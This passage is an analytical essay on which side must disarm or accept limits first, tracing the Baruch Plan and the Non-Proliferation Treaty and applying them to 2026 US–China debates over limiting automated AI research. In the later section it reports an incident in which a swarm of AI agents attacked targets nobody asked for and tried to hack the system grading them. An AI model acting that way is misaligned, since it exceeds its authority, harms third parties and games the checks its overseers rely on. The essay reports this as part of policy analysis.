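Negotiators can sometimes reduce how much each inspection reveals. In the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States asked for inspections "anytime anywhere" and then realised that it couldn't accept them itself. In the second round it proposed closer inspection at a single production plant, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. The United States accepted that some cheating might escape notice in return for keeping its other secrets. But the sensor worked because both sides knew where the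 plant was, whereas in 1946 the location itself was the secret.

If only the leader can divide its obligations, the follower's threshold stays at 0.4 while the leader's drops to about 0.45. With the estimates used above, the follower would still refuse to go first, but the leader would now agree to. This supports starting with small, reversible steps by the leader, such as a halt in production, and delaying the follower's irreversible disclosures until the follower has seen some of those steps. In that order, the United States would have had to accept some risk before it learned anything about Soviet uranium, and Baruch's conditions ruled that out.

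### Secret cheating, other countries and shifting power

The arithmetic assumes that each side can see whether the other has done what it promised. But the leader might scrap most of its bombs and hide two, or the follower might admit inspectors to every plant except one. This was a serious gap, because *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had ruled out relying mainly on inspection. Small steps do little to prevent secret cheating, and may even help a patient cheat, who can carry out the early ones honestly because they require giving up so little. A good record on several such steps is weak evidence that a side will carry out one that requires giving up much more.

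The United States and the Soviet Union could also have kept every promise they made to each other and still faced a third country with a bomb. Britain had restarted its own bomb project and tested a bomb in 1952, followed by France in 1960 and China in 1964. Allies could also make a deal harder to reach. Byrnes had offended the British and especially the French by dealing directly with Moscow in 1945.

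Perhaps the biggest simplification is keeping the value of "no agreement" fixed at 0. Both countries continued their bomb programmes during the talks, so that value kept changing. Suppose that after two years the follower is close to its own bomb, and no agreement is worth 2 to it. If the other numbers stay the same, it will now go first only if p is above 0.6, up from 0.4. No agreement has become worse for the leader, because it will soon face an armed rival. If no agreement is now worth −2 to the leader, the leader's threshold falls from 0.625 to 0.5.

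Delay should therefore have made the Soviet Union harder to satisfy and the United States more willing to take a risk. But American officials would have become more willing only if they knew how close the Soviet Union was to having a bomb. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, Groves still described the contest in the *Saturday Evening Post* as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation".

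## Whether the order of steps caused the failure

The two governments argued about the order of steps from June 1946 until the commission gave up in May 1948, but that does not prove that the order stopped them from agreeing. Either side could have used it to hide another objection. Some people have blamed the veto instead, and others have concluded that neither government wanted an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were so many causes that the talks would have failed even without some of them.

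### The argument for the order

Goldschmidt, who sat through the talks, said the Americans and Soviets could not agree on what kind of organisation would run the control system, or on the stages by which the United States would give up its bombs. There is plenty of support for the second point. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* concentrated on the stages in its first detailed attack on the Baruch Plan, and asked why the United States should be able to go on making bombs for most of the process. Wallace, in the extracts printed in *Wallace Again*, called a definite sequence "the most important question" in the atomic talks.

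The Soviet proposals of June 1947 come closest to isolating the order of steps as a cause, because Gromyko had by then accepted international inspectors with access to mines and plants. Goldschmidt wrote to his colleagues in France the next day that the chance of a general agreement had risen from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. He thought the same plan would have had great influence a year earlier. But the Soviet delegate insisted that governments put the ban into force before concluding the treaty on control, which Goldschmidt called a fundamental stumbling block.

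The majority rejected the Soviet plan on 5 April 1948, by nine votes to two. They had endorsed a joint statement by experts from Canada, China, France and Britain, with Goldschmidt writing for France. The experts objected to the order of steps, calling it "completely unrealistic" to expect a nation to renounce the bomb with no assurance that others could not make it. But they put three other objections first. The plan would not have prevented countries from diverting material to weapons, gave inspectors no effective means of finding secret plants, and made no provision for prompt enforcement. If Gromyko had dropped his condition about the order, these experts would still have had reasons to vote against him.

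After the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, a ban would no longer have disarmed only the United States. If the order of steps had been the only obstacle, agreement should then have become easier, but the two sides had still agreed on nothing when the commission closed in 1952. This suggests that they disagreed about more than who should disarm first. The comparison is imperfect because the American stockpile was much larger by then and relations were far worse than in 1946.

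### The quarrel over the veto

In his June speech to the commission, Baruch said that no country should be able to use a veto to protect itself after breaking its promise not to make atomic weapons. He wanted violations to bring "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", because "the bomb does not wait upon debate." Goldschmidt observed that the veto clause was the only part of the plan Baruch had conceived himself, and the part the Soviets found hardest to accept.

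The Soviets had reason to dislike giving up the veto, because the majority in the Security Council could then have declared the Soviet Union a violator and authorized a war against it in the name of the United Nations.

The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked the clause in the *Washington Post* on 20 June, the day after Gromyko presented his treaty. Acheson also criticised it, although Baruch had built his plan on the work of Acheson's committee. In Zaidi and Dafoe's summary, the two men argued that if a great power broke the agreement, cooperation in the United Nations would break down too, and a veto would make little difference. Wallace told Truman much the same in July. Once governments had ratified a treaty, he wrote, "the question of veto becomes meaningless", because the other signatories could respond to a violation as they saw fit, up to declaring war.

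Suppose the Soviet Union had seized one of the Authority's uranium plants in 1950. It could have used a veto to block a resolution in the Council, but the United States and its allies would still have decided for themselves whether to fight. If there had been no veto, the Council might have voted ten to one for punishment. That would have given these countries legal cover, but they would still have had to fight the war with no additional troops.

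The critics' argument works less well for small countries. If Poland had hidden a laboratory, economic sanctions might have made it stop, and a Soviet veto could have blocked those sanctions. Baruch's clause would therefore have done some good, though not against the violations that worried him most.

Baruch held on to the clause for six months, which is odd if it achieved so little. He had refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants' report, and the veto clause made the plan his own. The historian Gregg Herken, whose *The Winning Weapon* is the main source for Zaidi and Dafoe, also suggests that Baruch trapped himself by telling politicians and the public that the clause was vital, because he could not easily tell them afterwards that it wasn't. By September 1946 he had also become obsessed with even the smallest shifts in public support for his proposals.

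The dispute over the veto probably soured the talks more than it decided their outcome. By December 1946 the quarrel had narrowed to the veto on punishment. If that had been the real obstacle, the two sides should have come closer to agreement. Instead they spent the next year and a half arguing about ownership, inspection and the order of steps. In the week before he presented his 1947 plan, Gromyko called international ownership and management of atomic plants "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

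### Whether either government wanted an agreement

Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Holloway, writing for the Wilson Center, warns against reading too much into the care Stalin and Molotov took over their position at the UN the following year, because they may not have thought an agreement possible, or even desirable. Since they were already building their own bomb, it made sense for them to criticise the American plan and offer a coherent alternative.

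The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, are at least as sceptical. Zaidi and Dafoe cite them for the view that the Soviet government did not expect anyone to accept Gromyko's treaty and proposed it as propaganda, and perhaps also to learn more about the American programme. Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb or an arms race, and thought he could catch up or compensate with larger conventional forces.

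Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a Soviet bomb. His next sentence was, "He well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." The second sentence leaves Stalin's motive unclear, though people quote the first as proof that the talks were hopeless. No order of steps could have satisfied Stalin if he wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did. But he may have wanted one because he expected the Americans to keep theirs, in which case his refusal came from the same distrust that made the order so hard to settle. Gromyko did not say which it was, and he was speaking after four decades of an arms race.

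The crash programme does not settle the matter either, because a government that hoped for an agreement but doubted it would get one might well have started such a programme as insurance. The United States also went on making bombs while it negotiated. Goldschmidt thought the Soviet leadership may have offered inspection in 1947 only because its condition about the ban guaranteed that the West would refuse. He may be right, but the West never tested the offer. The commission gave it very few meetings, and the majority never treated it as a possible basis for discussion.

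Many American officials also had reasons to prefer no agreement, because they valued the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet army and as a source of diplomatic pressure. In January 1946 Groves told Congress that the choice was between a "hard-boiled, realistic enforceable world agreement" outlawing the bomb and exclusive supremacy for the United States and its dependable allies. If atomic weapons were going to exist, he wrote, "we must have the best, the biggest and the most." His position allowed for international control in principle, but he thought the United States could give up the bomb only once governments had enforceably outlawed war itself, and he did not expect that to happen.

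Shane Maddock, in *Nuclear Apartheid* (2010), argues that Baruch and his advisers would rather the plan fail than make further concessions, because failure would leave the United States dominant for decades. He also suggests that Baruch may have designed the plan as propaganda. Truman's commitment is harder to judge. He was attracted to international control in early 1946, and Craig and Radchenko think he began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. By the middle of the year he had decided that concessions would not change Soviet behaviour. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that from then on his administration negotiated only for propaganda.

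That is a little too sweeping, since Baruch's staff were still considering a halt to bomb production that October. There is also a good case that the people who devised the plan meant it. Zaidi and Dafoe themselves find "every indication" that the consultants believed their scheme could work. According to Goldschmidt, the Western experts at the UN were completely convinced that atomic plants were too dangerous to leave under national control, although most of their governments were not. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had no illusions about Stalin, wrote in 1961 that the Baruch Plan showed considerable generosity for a country with a monopoly.

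Sincerity therefore varied from person to person, and someone could sincerely want an agreement while insisting on terms the other side could not accept. Barton Bernstein similarly argued in his 1974 article *The Quest for Security* that neither country was ready to take the risks the other required, which would explain the failure without bad faith on either side.

### How long the Americans expected to stay ahead

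In September 1944 Bush and the chemist James Conant, who advised the government on the bomb project, told Stimson that other countries could catch up within four years. From November 1945 Groves usually said the Soviets would need twenty years. Goldschmidt recalled that most scientific experts had calculated three to six years, but that governments disbelieved or forgot these forecasts. As the years passed, even many of the scientists kept thinking the Soviet bomb was several years away.

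| Forecast | When made | When the monopoly would end |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | By about 1948 |
| Most scientific experts, as Goldschmidt recalled | Not stated | 1948 to 1951, if they counted from 1945 |
| "Pincher", an American war plan | 1946 | Probably not before 1956 |
| Groves | From November 1945 | About 1965 |
| First Soviet test | | August 1949 |

Bush and Conant's four-year estimate was about a year too short if counted from their memorandum, but accurate to within a few weeks if counted from the first American test in July 1945.

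Groves's estimate was so wrong largely because of his assumptions about uranium. The United States and its allies were secretly buying up the world's supply, and in December 1945 he claimed they controlled 97 per cent of world output. He thought the Soviets had only poor ore, which they could not exploit quickly without a "revolution in extraction techniques". Because the buying was secret, few people could check his reasoning. Secrecy rules inside the bomb project had also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing the opposite in late 1944 and early 1945. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman's belief in a long monopoly came directly from Groves.

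Outsiders could have spotted a problem with his estimate, since the Soviet economy was easily large enough to pay for a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe cite a rough calculation by Carl Shulman that Soviet output in 1946 was about fourteen times the total cost of the American project.

Groves's forecast that the American monopoly would last twenty years made concessions look like a large sacrifice. If the transition to international control had taken five years from 1946, the United States would have given up its bombs in 1951, with some fourteen years of monopoly still to come on his estimate. On Bush and Conant's estimate, the monopoly would have ended before the transition did. An official who believed them had good reason to bargain with the monopoly quickly, before it lost most of its value.

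But expecting a short American monopoly was not necessarily a reason to accept the Soviet order. If the Soviets were only three years from a bomb, a ban without inspectors was more dangerous, because they could have finished a bomb in secret soon after the Americans had scrapped theirs. Bush expected a short monopoly and still wanted to leave the American bombs until last. A better forecast would probably have made the Americans more eager for an agreement and more willing to fix dates, but it would not by itself have persuaded them to disarm first.

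Some officials became more flexible when they lost faith in the bomb's usefulness. Byrnes turned to cooperation in late 1945 after he found that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In 1944 Stimson wanted Moscow to liberalise at home in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he had dropped that condition, partly because he saw how unlikely the Soviets were to agree.

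### Several causes at once

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They cite the advantage that any sequence of stages would have given one side, the risks of inspection, weak support for control in Washington, Stalin's hostility to it, and the growing conflict over Europe and Iran. They think better policymaking would not have been enough. Even a signed agreement might soon have collapsed, because monitoring was difficult and politics was changing fast.

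American domestic politics made things worse. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and soon regretted it. Bernstein points out that American scientists spent far more energy in 1946 on keeping their country's atomic programme under civilian control than on examining the plans for international control. Goldschmidt thought the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in July, pushed other countries towards programmes of their own, the opposite of what the consultants had wanted. The act cut off even Britain from American atomic information, and the following January Britain decided to build its own bomb in secret.

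Zaidi and Dafoe have to change a great deal about history to find a version in which the talks succeeded. The Soviet Union might have accepted a junior position. Stalin might have died in the autumn of 1945, and the historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that his successors might have been more accommodating. The two countries might have had fewer conflicting interests, or equal military power. Leaders might have worried far more about an arms race.

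The case for overdetermination is persuasive, but the causes were less separate than it implies. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that they were interrelated, and that the strategic obstacles tended to produce the lack of support. If Stalin refused control partly because he expected the Americans to keep their bombs, his refusal was partly a result of the problem of who must disarm first, not an independent cause of failure. Unequal military power was not independent of that problem either. Zaidi and Dafoe think equal power would have helped because the two sides could then have found a symmetrical bargain, and under such a bargain neither would have had to go first.

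At most, the evidence shows that the dispute over the order of steps was enough to block the proposals actually made. Neither government would accept the other's sequence, and no treaty could come into force without an agreed one. But there is no good evidence that a better sequence would have produced a treaty. The two governments would still have disagreed about ownership, and Stalin may have wanted a bomb on any terms.

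### A treaty that bound the followers first

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 shows that an agreement can survive even if it first binds the countries that are behind. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspection of their nuclear materials. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all exploded a bomb before 1967, and the treaty let them keep their weapons. In return, those of the five that joined promised "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but they set no date.

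By February 1986, 127 states without the bomb had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Goldschmidt found this ironic, because he and his fellow experts had called such a step completely unrealistic in 1948. The comparison somewhat overstates what the treaty achieved, since most of these countries had no bombs to destroy and gave up only the option of building them. Gromyko, however, had asked the United States to scrap weapons it was relying on.

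The order was acceptable partly because the United States and the Soviet Union were no longer asking each other to go first. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes a forecast by Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense in the 1960s, that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and many others after that as the cost fell. The two powers both wanted to prevent this and tacitly worked together to do so.

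The followers gained something too. A country that renounced the bomb could expect many of its neighbours to do the same, and the treaty protected its right to peaceful nuclear energy. Some, such as West Germany and Japan, were also defended by their American ally. They gave up less by accepting inspection than the Soviet Union would have in 1946. Inspectors did not visit uranium mines, because some of the main Western producers wanted to protect their commercial secrets. The treaty initially ran for only 25 years, and a member could leave on three months' notice.

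But the treaty did not bind true rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union put no limits on each other, and the countries most determined to have a bomb could stay out. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an extract from the same article, says that France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa did so, and compares the early treaty to a white picket fence. Of the eight countries on McNamara's list, Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany joined. China, India, Israel and South Africa stayed out at first, and all four built bombs. The treaty may have helped some governments to hold back, but it did little to stop those that had already decided to build a bomb.

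The victors of the Second World War bound weaker countries first and offered them little in return. The peace treaties of February 1947 required Bulgaria, Finland, Hungary, Italy and Romania to renounce atomic weapons but placed no such limit on the victors. About eight years later, supporters of a French bomb used France's privileged position over Germany as one of their arguments.

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) contrast the Baruch Plan of 1946 with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They think the plan failed because Moscow saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of what researchers have taken from nuclear history, reports their claim that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could do the other terrible damage in a nuclear war. By then, both also saw an interest in keeping the bomb from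 spreading.

The claim that mutual vulnerability made the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty possible fits the timing and explains why Washington and Moscow could work together. It explains less well why Sweden or Australia signed, since neither could threaten a superpower. Mutual vulnerability also arrived at about the same time as the fear that many more states would get nuclear weapons, and with only one such treaty to study, nobody can tell which mattered more. The end of the American monopoly was not enough to produce the treaty, which came nineteen years after the first Soviet test.

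The nuclear powers' half of the bargain is still in dispute. When Goldschmidt wrote in 1986, the superpowers had tens of thousands of weapons, and he described the arms race as continuing unhindered. Washington and Moscow later made deep cuts through treaties with each other, but no nuclear power that joined the bargain has given up its arsenal. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon estimates that China has just over 600 warheads and judges that Beijing has "no appetite" for arms control talks. That judgement comes from a rival, though it matches the lack of negotiations. In a January 2026 brief, the Quincy Institute, an American foreign policy think tank, argues that nuclear cooperation among the United States, Russia and China has broken down in recent years, although all three would still benefit from it.

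The nuclear powers' promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness as Baruch's. Baruch offered American disarmament once control was "adequate", and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith. Neither promise included a date or a test that would show when it had been broken. The other members had one good opportunity to press for these in 1995, when the treaty's first 25 years ran out, but they extended it indefinitely in return for further promises.

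Nearly all the countries that promised not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have stayed in it. Leaving would hurt the nuclear powers less than the country that left, because some of its neighbours would abandon their own restraint and the rest would be alarmed. The non-nuclear countries' obligations can therefore last for decades while the nuclear powers put off theirs. In 1946 Soviet diplomats feared being bound by such a bargain while the United States kept its bombs. Andrei Gromyko, who had argued the Soviet case against the Baruch Plan, was at the ceremony in 1968 when the Soviet Union signed the treaty as one of the countries allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

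## Who would be bound first by limits on automated AI research

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on his industry to slow down and asked Washington to hold China back. Chinese officials and state newspapers objected within two days. President Trump rejected any slowdown. No government had proposed a treaty, but the argument was about who should hold back first, much as it had been between Baruch and Gromyko.

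### How automated research affects a lead

Research automation means using AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better ones. Most of this work happens on computers. Researchers write code, test a training method on a small scale, read the results and decide what to try next. An AI system that can do some of this speeds up work on its successor, and a better successor can do more of it. AI researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

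Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that the loop is starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. He thinks it is the main reason AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer. Anthropic had published a report on the subject on 4 June. The Council on Foreign Relations, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, highlights the company's warning of a breakthrough perhaps two years away. The essay and the report are both company accounts of its own work, which outsiders cannot easily check.

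A country that is behind in AI has a particular reason to want automated research. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips, and a country that cannot buy enough of them has to make better use of those it has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a country with one-ninth of its rival's computing power could match the rival's present models in two years. If automated research doubled the pace of improvement, the country would need only one year. A leader that controls the supply of chips might therefore worry that a rival's automated research would make that control less useful.

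A leader that wants to slow down for safety must also consider how long its lead will last. Suppose it is six months ahead, which is about how long Scher and colleagues thought the United States could pause before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the leader halves its pace while the follower stays at full speed, the follower gains half a month every month and catches up after a year. If the follower is also slowed to three-quarters speed, the lead lasts two years. If both work at half speed, the follower never catches up.

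In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(f − l) months, where f and l are the paces of the follower and the leader as fractions of normal. Anything that lowers f gives the leader more time to be careful, but it also helps a leader that only wants to stay ahead. The follower cannot easily tell which kind of leader it faces, which is a large part of why it would hesitate to accept limits first.

### Four positions on who should hold back

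There are four broad positions a leader could take on limits:

1. **No limits.** Everyone develops AI as fast as they can, and the leader tries to stay in front.
2. **Lead first.** The leader keeps chips, models and know-how from its rival in order to widen its lead, and seeks an agreement later from that stronger position.
3. **Rival first.** The leader demands that its rival accept limits on research, or inspection, before the leader accepts anything comparable.
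4. **Equal limits.** Both sides accept the same limits and the same inspections together.

Trump is closest to the no-limits position. On 13 September he said "We're leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*. The next day he called the efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, as reported in KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He objects to limits on the pace of American development, but his government does restrict who may use American AI. In 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

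Amodei is the best-documented supporter of the lead-first position, but he fits it only loosely because he also wants American companies to slow down. He lists coordination with authoritarian governments as the last of three steps, but says the steps need not come strictly in order.

Most supporters of equal limits are researchers. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have written a full draft treaty. The institute wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Larsen, Dean and colleagues, in *AI 2040*, recommend a deal between the United States and China under which all AI research becomes public. Chinese officials often call for reciprocity, which sounds like equal limits, but they use the word in general statements about cooperation and have not applied it to particular limits on research.

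No government appears to have formally demanded that its rival accept limits first. Neither does Amodei, whose three steps do not require China to accept limits before the United States does. The measures he wants against China do not need its consent. A country that cannot buy American chips has lost something, but it has not made any promises, admitted inspectors or given up any of its own research.

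The rival-first position is therefore hypothetical, but it could easily develop from the lead-first position. Suppose the United States spent three years widening its lead and then opened talks. It would have more to lose from sharing its methods or stopping its own automated research, and China would have more to gain. American negotiators could offer to resume chip sales once inspectors had confirmed that Chinese laboratories had stopped automating their research, and promise to discuss American limits afterwards. China would give up its automated research and the secrecy of its laboratories to regain access to chips it used to be able to buy. The United States could end the deal at any point by stopping the sales.

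A government that holds the lead-first position need not move to the rival-first one. If its lead grew, it might instead accept equal limits, because it would still be ahead when they took effect. But Chinese commentators already treat the lead-first position as if it were the rival-first one, so the difference may matter less in practice than in theory.

### The American case for keeping the lead

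Amodei begins with safety, describing an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He argues that if slowing down gave researchers another year or two before models reached critical levels of ability, they could use the time to greatly reduce the risk.

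His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Some of this would be legally difficult without help from governments.
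3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators immediately, without waiting for other companies or China. Amodei wants governments to require Anthropic's competitors to do the same. He considers the evaluators essential to verifying any later promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

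In that respect the leader would go first, because an American company would accept inspection before any rival had agreed to anything, and American companies would accept limits on their pace before China did. But Amodei has in mind evaluators such as METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, and he gives foreign inspectors no part in this step. A Chinese official would have to rely on the evaluators' account of what was happening inside Anthropic. The commitment also covers Anthropic's conduct rather than its speed, so the company could keep it in full and still automate its research as fast as it judged safe.

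In Amodei's plan, China is both a rival to slow down and a partner that the world will eventually need. Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chen adds that he wanted action against distillation, the practice of training one model on the output of another. Amodei wrote that these measures, if the United States carried them out well, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in People's Daily Online, 2026, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*), the period in which he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically.

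He also wrote that pacing AI worldwide "will require cooperation with China". In a television interview the day after the essay appeared, he said the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. His measures against China are best understood as an answer to that dilemma. If American companies slow down, something has to stop a rival from using the time to overtake them, and export controls can do that without requiring Washington to trust Beijing.

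Before Anthropic argued for slowing down, it argued that democracies should keep their lead in AI. In a paper on two possible futures for 2028, it says they must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for using AI. It describes their advantage in computing power as substantial and says their task is largely to avoid squandering it. Chhabra (2025) made the same case to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the company's behalf. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. By then Anthropic had barred majority Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were based, from using its models.

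Trump's argument is simpler. He argues that if AI determines which country will be the most powerful, any slowdown that the rival does not match helps the rival, and a promise that nobody can verify is worthless. Amodei shares his worry about a Chinese lead, which he thinks would put the whole world in grave danger. They disagree about whether the United States can safely develop AI as fast as possible. Trump sees the danger as losing the race, while Amodei also thinks the winner could lose control of its own systems.

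Amodei's dates do not fit together very well. He fears a dangerous swarm within a year but expects his measures to widen the American lead over three to five years. Export controls act slowly, since a country keeps the chips it already has. They would do little to prevent an accident at a Chinese laboratory in 2027, and the damage from an AI system that took over the internet would cross borders. If the danger is as close as he thinks, the third step is needed well before the lead is at its widest.

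His critics also point out that Anthropic would profit from what he proposes. Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the Global Times that rapidly improving Chinese open-source models threaten the company's business. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. Both have a point about his incentives, but neither explains why he would invite outsiders into his company, which could embarrass it, or why he would ask for limits on American progress.

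### The Chinese case against going first

On 14 September, when asked about the essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. The day before, a senior Chinese security official had published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

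The Commerce Ministry was blunter, although accounts differ about what it was responding to. KPBS reports that the ministry said the United States was pursuing a "monopoly of the AI industry" when it rejected an advisory in which three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. Stan, citing the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States wanted technological hegemony in AI. If so, the ministry was treating a businessman's essay as American policy while the American president was denouncing the essay's main proposal.

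The Global Times went further in an editorial, which carries less weight than a ministry's statement but bears more directly on who goes first. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" whose true aim was to curb China's AI development and shut China out of global governance, and said that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, told the newspaper that the plan contradicts itself because Amodei accepts that pacing AI will need China's cooperation, yet wants to restrict China's chips, computing power and models and says openly that he is trying to widen the American lead.

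The two aims are compatible in principle, since a government can compete with a rival and still bargain with it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades. But Xiang is right about how the combination looks from Beijing. Amodei has said publicly that he wants the time partly to widen the American lead, and a Chinese negotiator who agreed to limits during those three to five years would be helping to widen it.

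China was complaining about chip controls well before this. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American export rules, then softened the wording. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) reports the reply from China's Commerce Ministry, which said the United States was interfering even with how Chinese companies used Chinese chips inside China.

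These general complaints support a more specific argument against China going first. A country can improve its AI with more chips or with better methods. The United States already restricts China's supply of chips. If China also limited its automated research, it would restrict its own search for better methods, while American companies kept both sources of improvement. China could keep its position relative to the United States if both countries accepted such a limit. If it accepted one alone, it would fall further behind every month and have nothing left to offer in exchange for American restraint later.

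In their official statements, Chinese officials do not say what China would do instead. Guo told reporters on 28 September that talks with Washington should be based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and that the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He did not offer to limit Chinese research if the United States limited its own. An American official could fairly reply that "reciprocity" commits nobody to anything until someone specifies what the two sides would exchange. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has also promoted the country as a pioneer of open-source AI. Anyone can download an open model and build on it, so the more such models are in circulation, the harder it would be to enforce a limit on a few large laboratories.

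### What the detailed proposals would require

Researchers have been more specific than either government about who would have to do what. The table includes Amodei's plan for comparison.

| Proposal | Limited first | Inspected first | What the leader gives up at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's three steps | Companies in democracies, by agreement; China, through export controls | American companies, beginning with Anthropic | Some privacy, then some speed |
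| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | Both, starting with the largest groups of chips | Freedom to train larger models, and eventually its lead |
| Staged scenario by Scher and colleagues | Nobody until the third stage | Nobody at first; both make declarations | Some information about its chips and research |
| *AI 2040* | The United States and China under one deal, with no order between them in the introduction | Everyone, because all AI research becomes public | The secrecy of its research |

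Scher and colleagues measure limits in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. No country could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ of them, a limit below what developers had already used for some well-known models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both on site, and either could refuse. Below 10²², nobody would need permission. The two governments would also run the governing council at first, and each would have a veto over its decisions, so neither could be outvoted in the way the Soviet Union expected to be in 1946.

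Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored building. Inspectors could not find all of these at once, so a ban that began on the first day might leave one side bound before it could check on the other. The draft deals with this by registering the largest groups first:

| Size of group (H100s or equivalent) | Time needed to reach the banned scale | Registered by |
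|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The deadlines roughly follow how fast a group of chips of each size could break the rule, though a group of 9,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in under two days and would not have to register until day 10. A run that only just broke the limit would be smaller than some that developers had carried out before the treaty, so one such run would probably not change much. Hiding a large group of chips for a year would be more serious. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and these would be missing from the official sales records.

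Starting with the largest groups would also put more of the early burden on the leader, if Anthropic is right that democracies have far more computing power. The uranium survey proposed in 1946 would have had the opposite effect. Scher and colleagues say that their treaty "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that inspection could leak sensitive information. A developer would have to show the treaty's inspectors its training code and data, though the inspectors could not take copies.

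Under the draft, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or permanently disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. This is meant to prevent the kind of hidden veto that Zaidi and Dafoe saw in the Baruch Plan. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger measures that they left out, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips. It is doubtful whether anyone could make the United States or China dismantle its data centres. The draft allows other members to use force as a last resort, but that would be a desperate way to deal with a nuclear power.

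Automating AI research would make the draft's limits on research harder to enforce. Those limits depend partly on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence about the few thousand or tens of thousands of people with the skills to advance AI. If AI systems did most of that work, inspectors would have fewer people to interview and fewer potential whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues wanted governments to stop before anyone built a system that could substantially automate AI development. After that, they write, governments would have to control the running of finished models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more intrusive.

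Amodei thinks AI has begun to build its successors. If he is right, a ban on training large models would no longer treat the two sides equally, even though its wording applied to both. The leader would keep the better research systems it had already trained, while the follower could not train its own. The treaty would forbid the leader from using those systems for restricted research, but the leader could break that rule without a new training run that inspectors might notice. Baruch's ban on national weapons research had a similar flaw.

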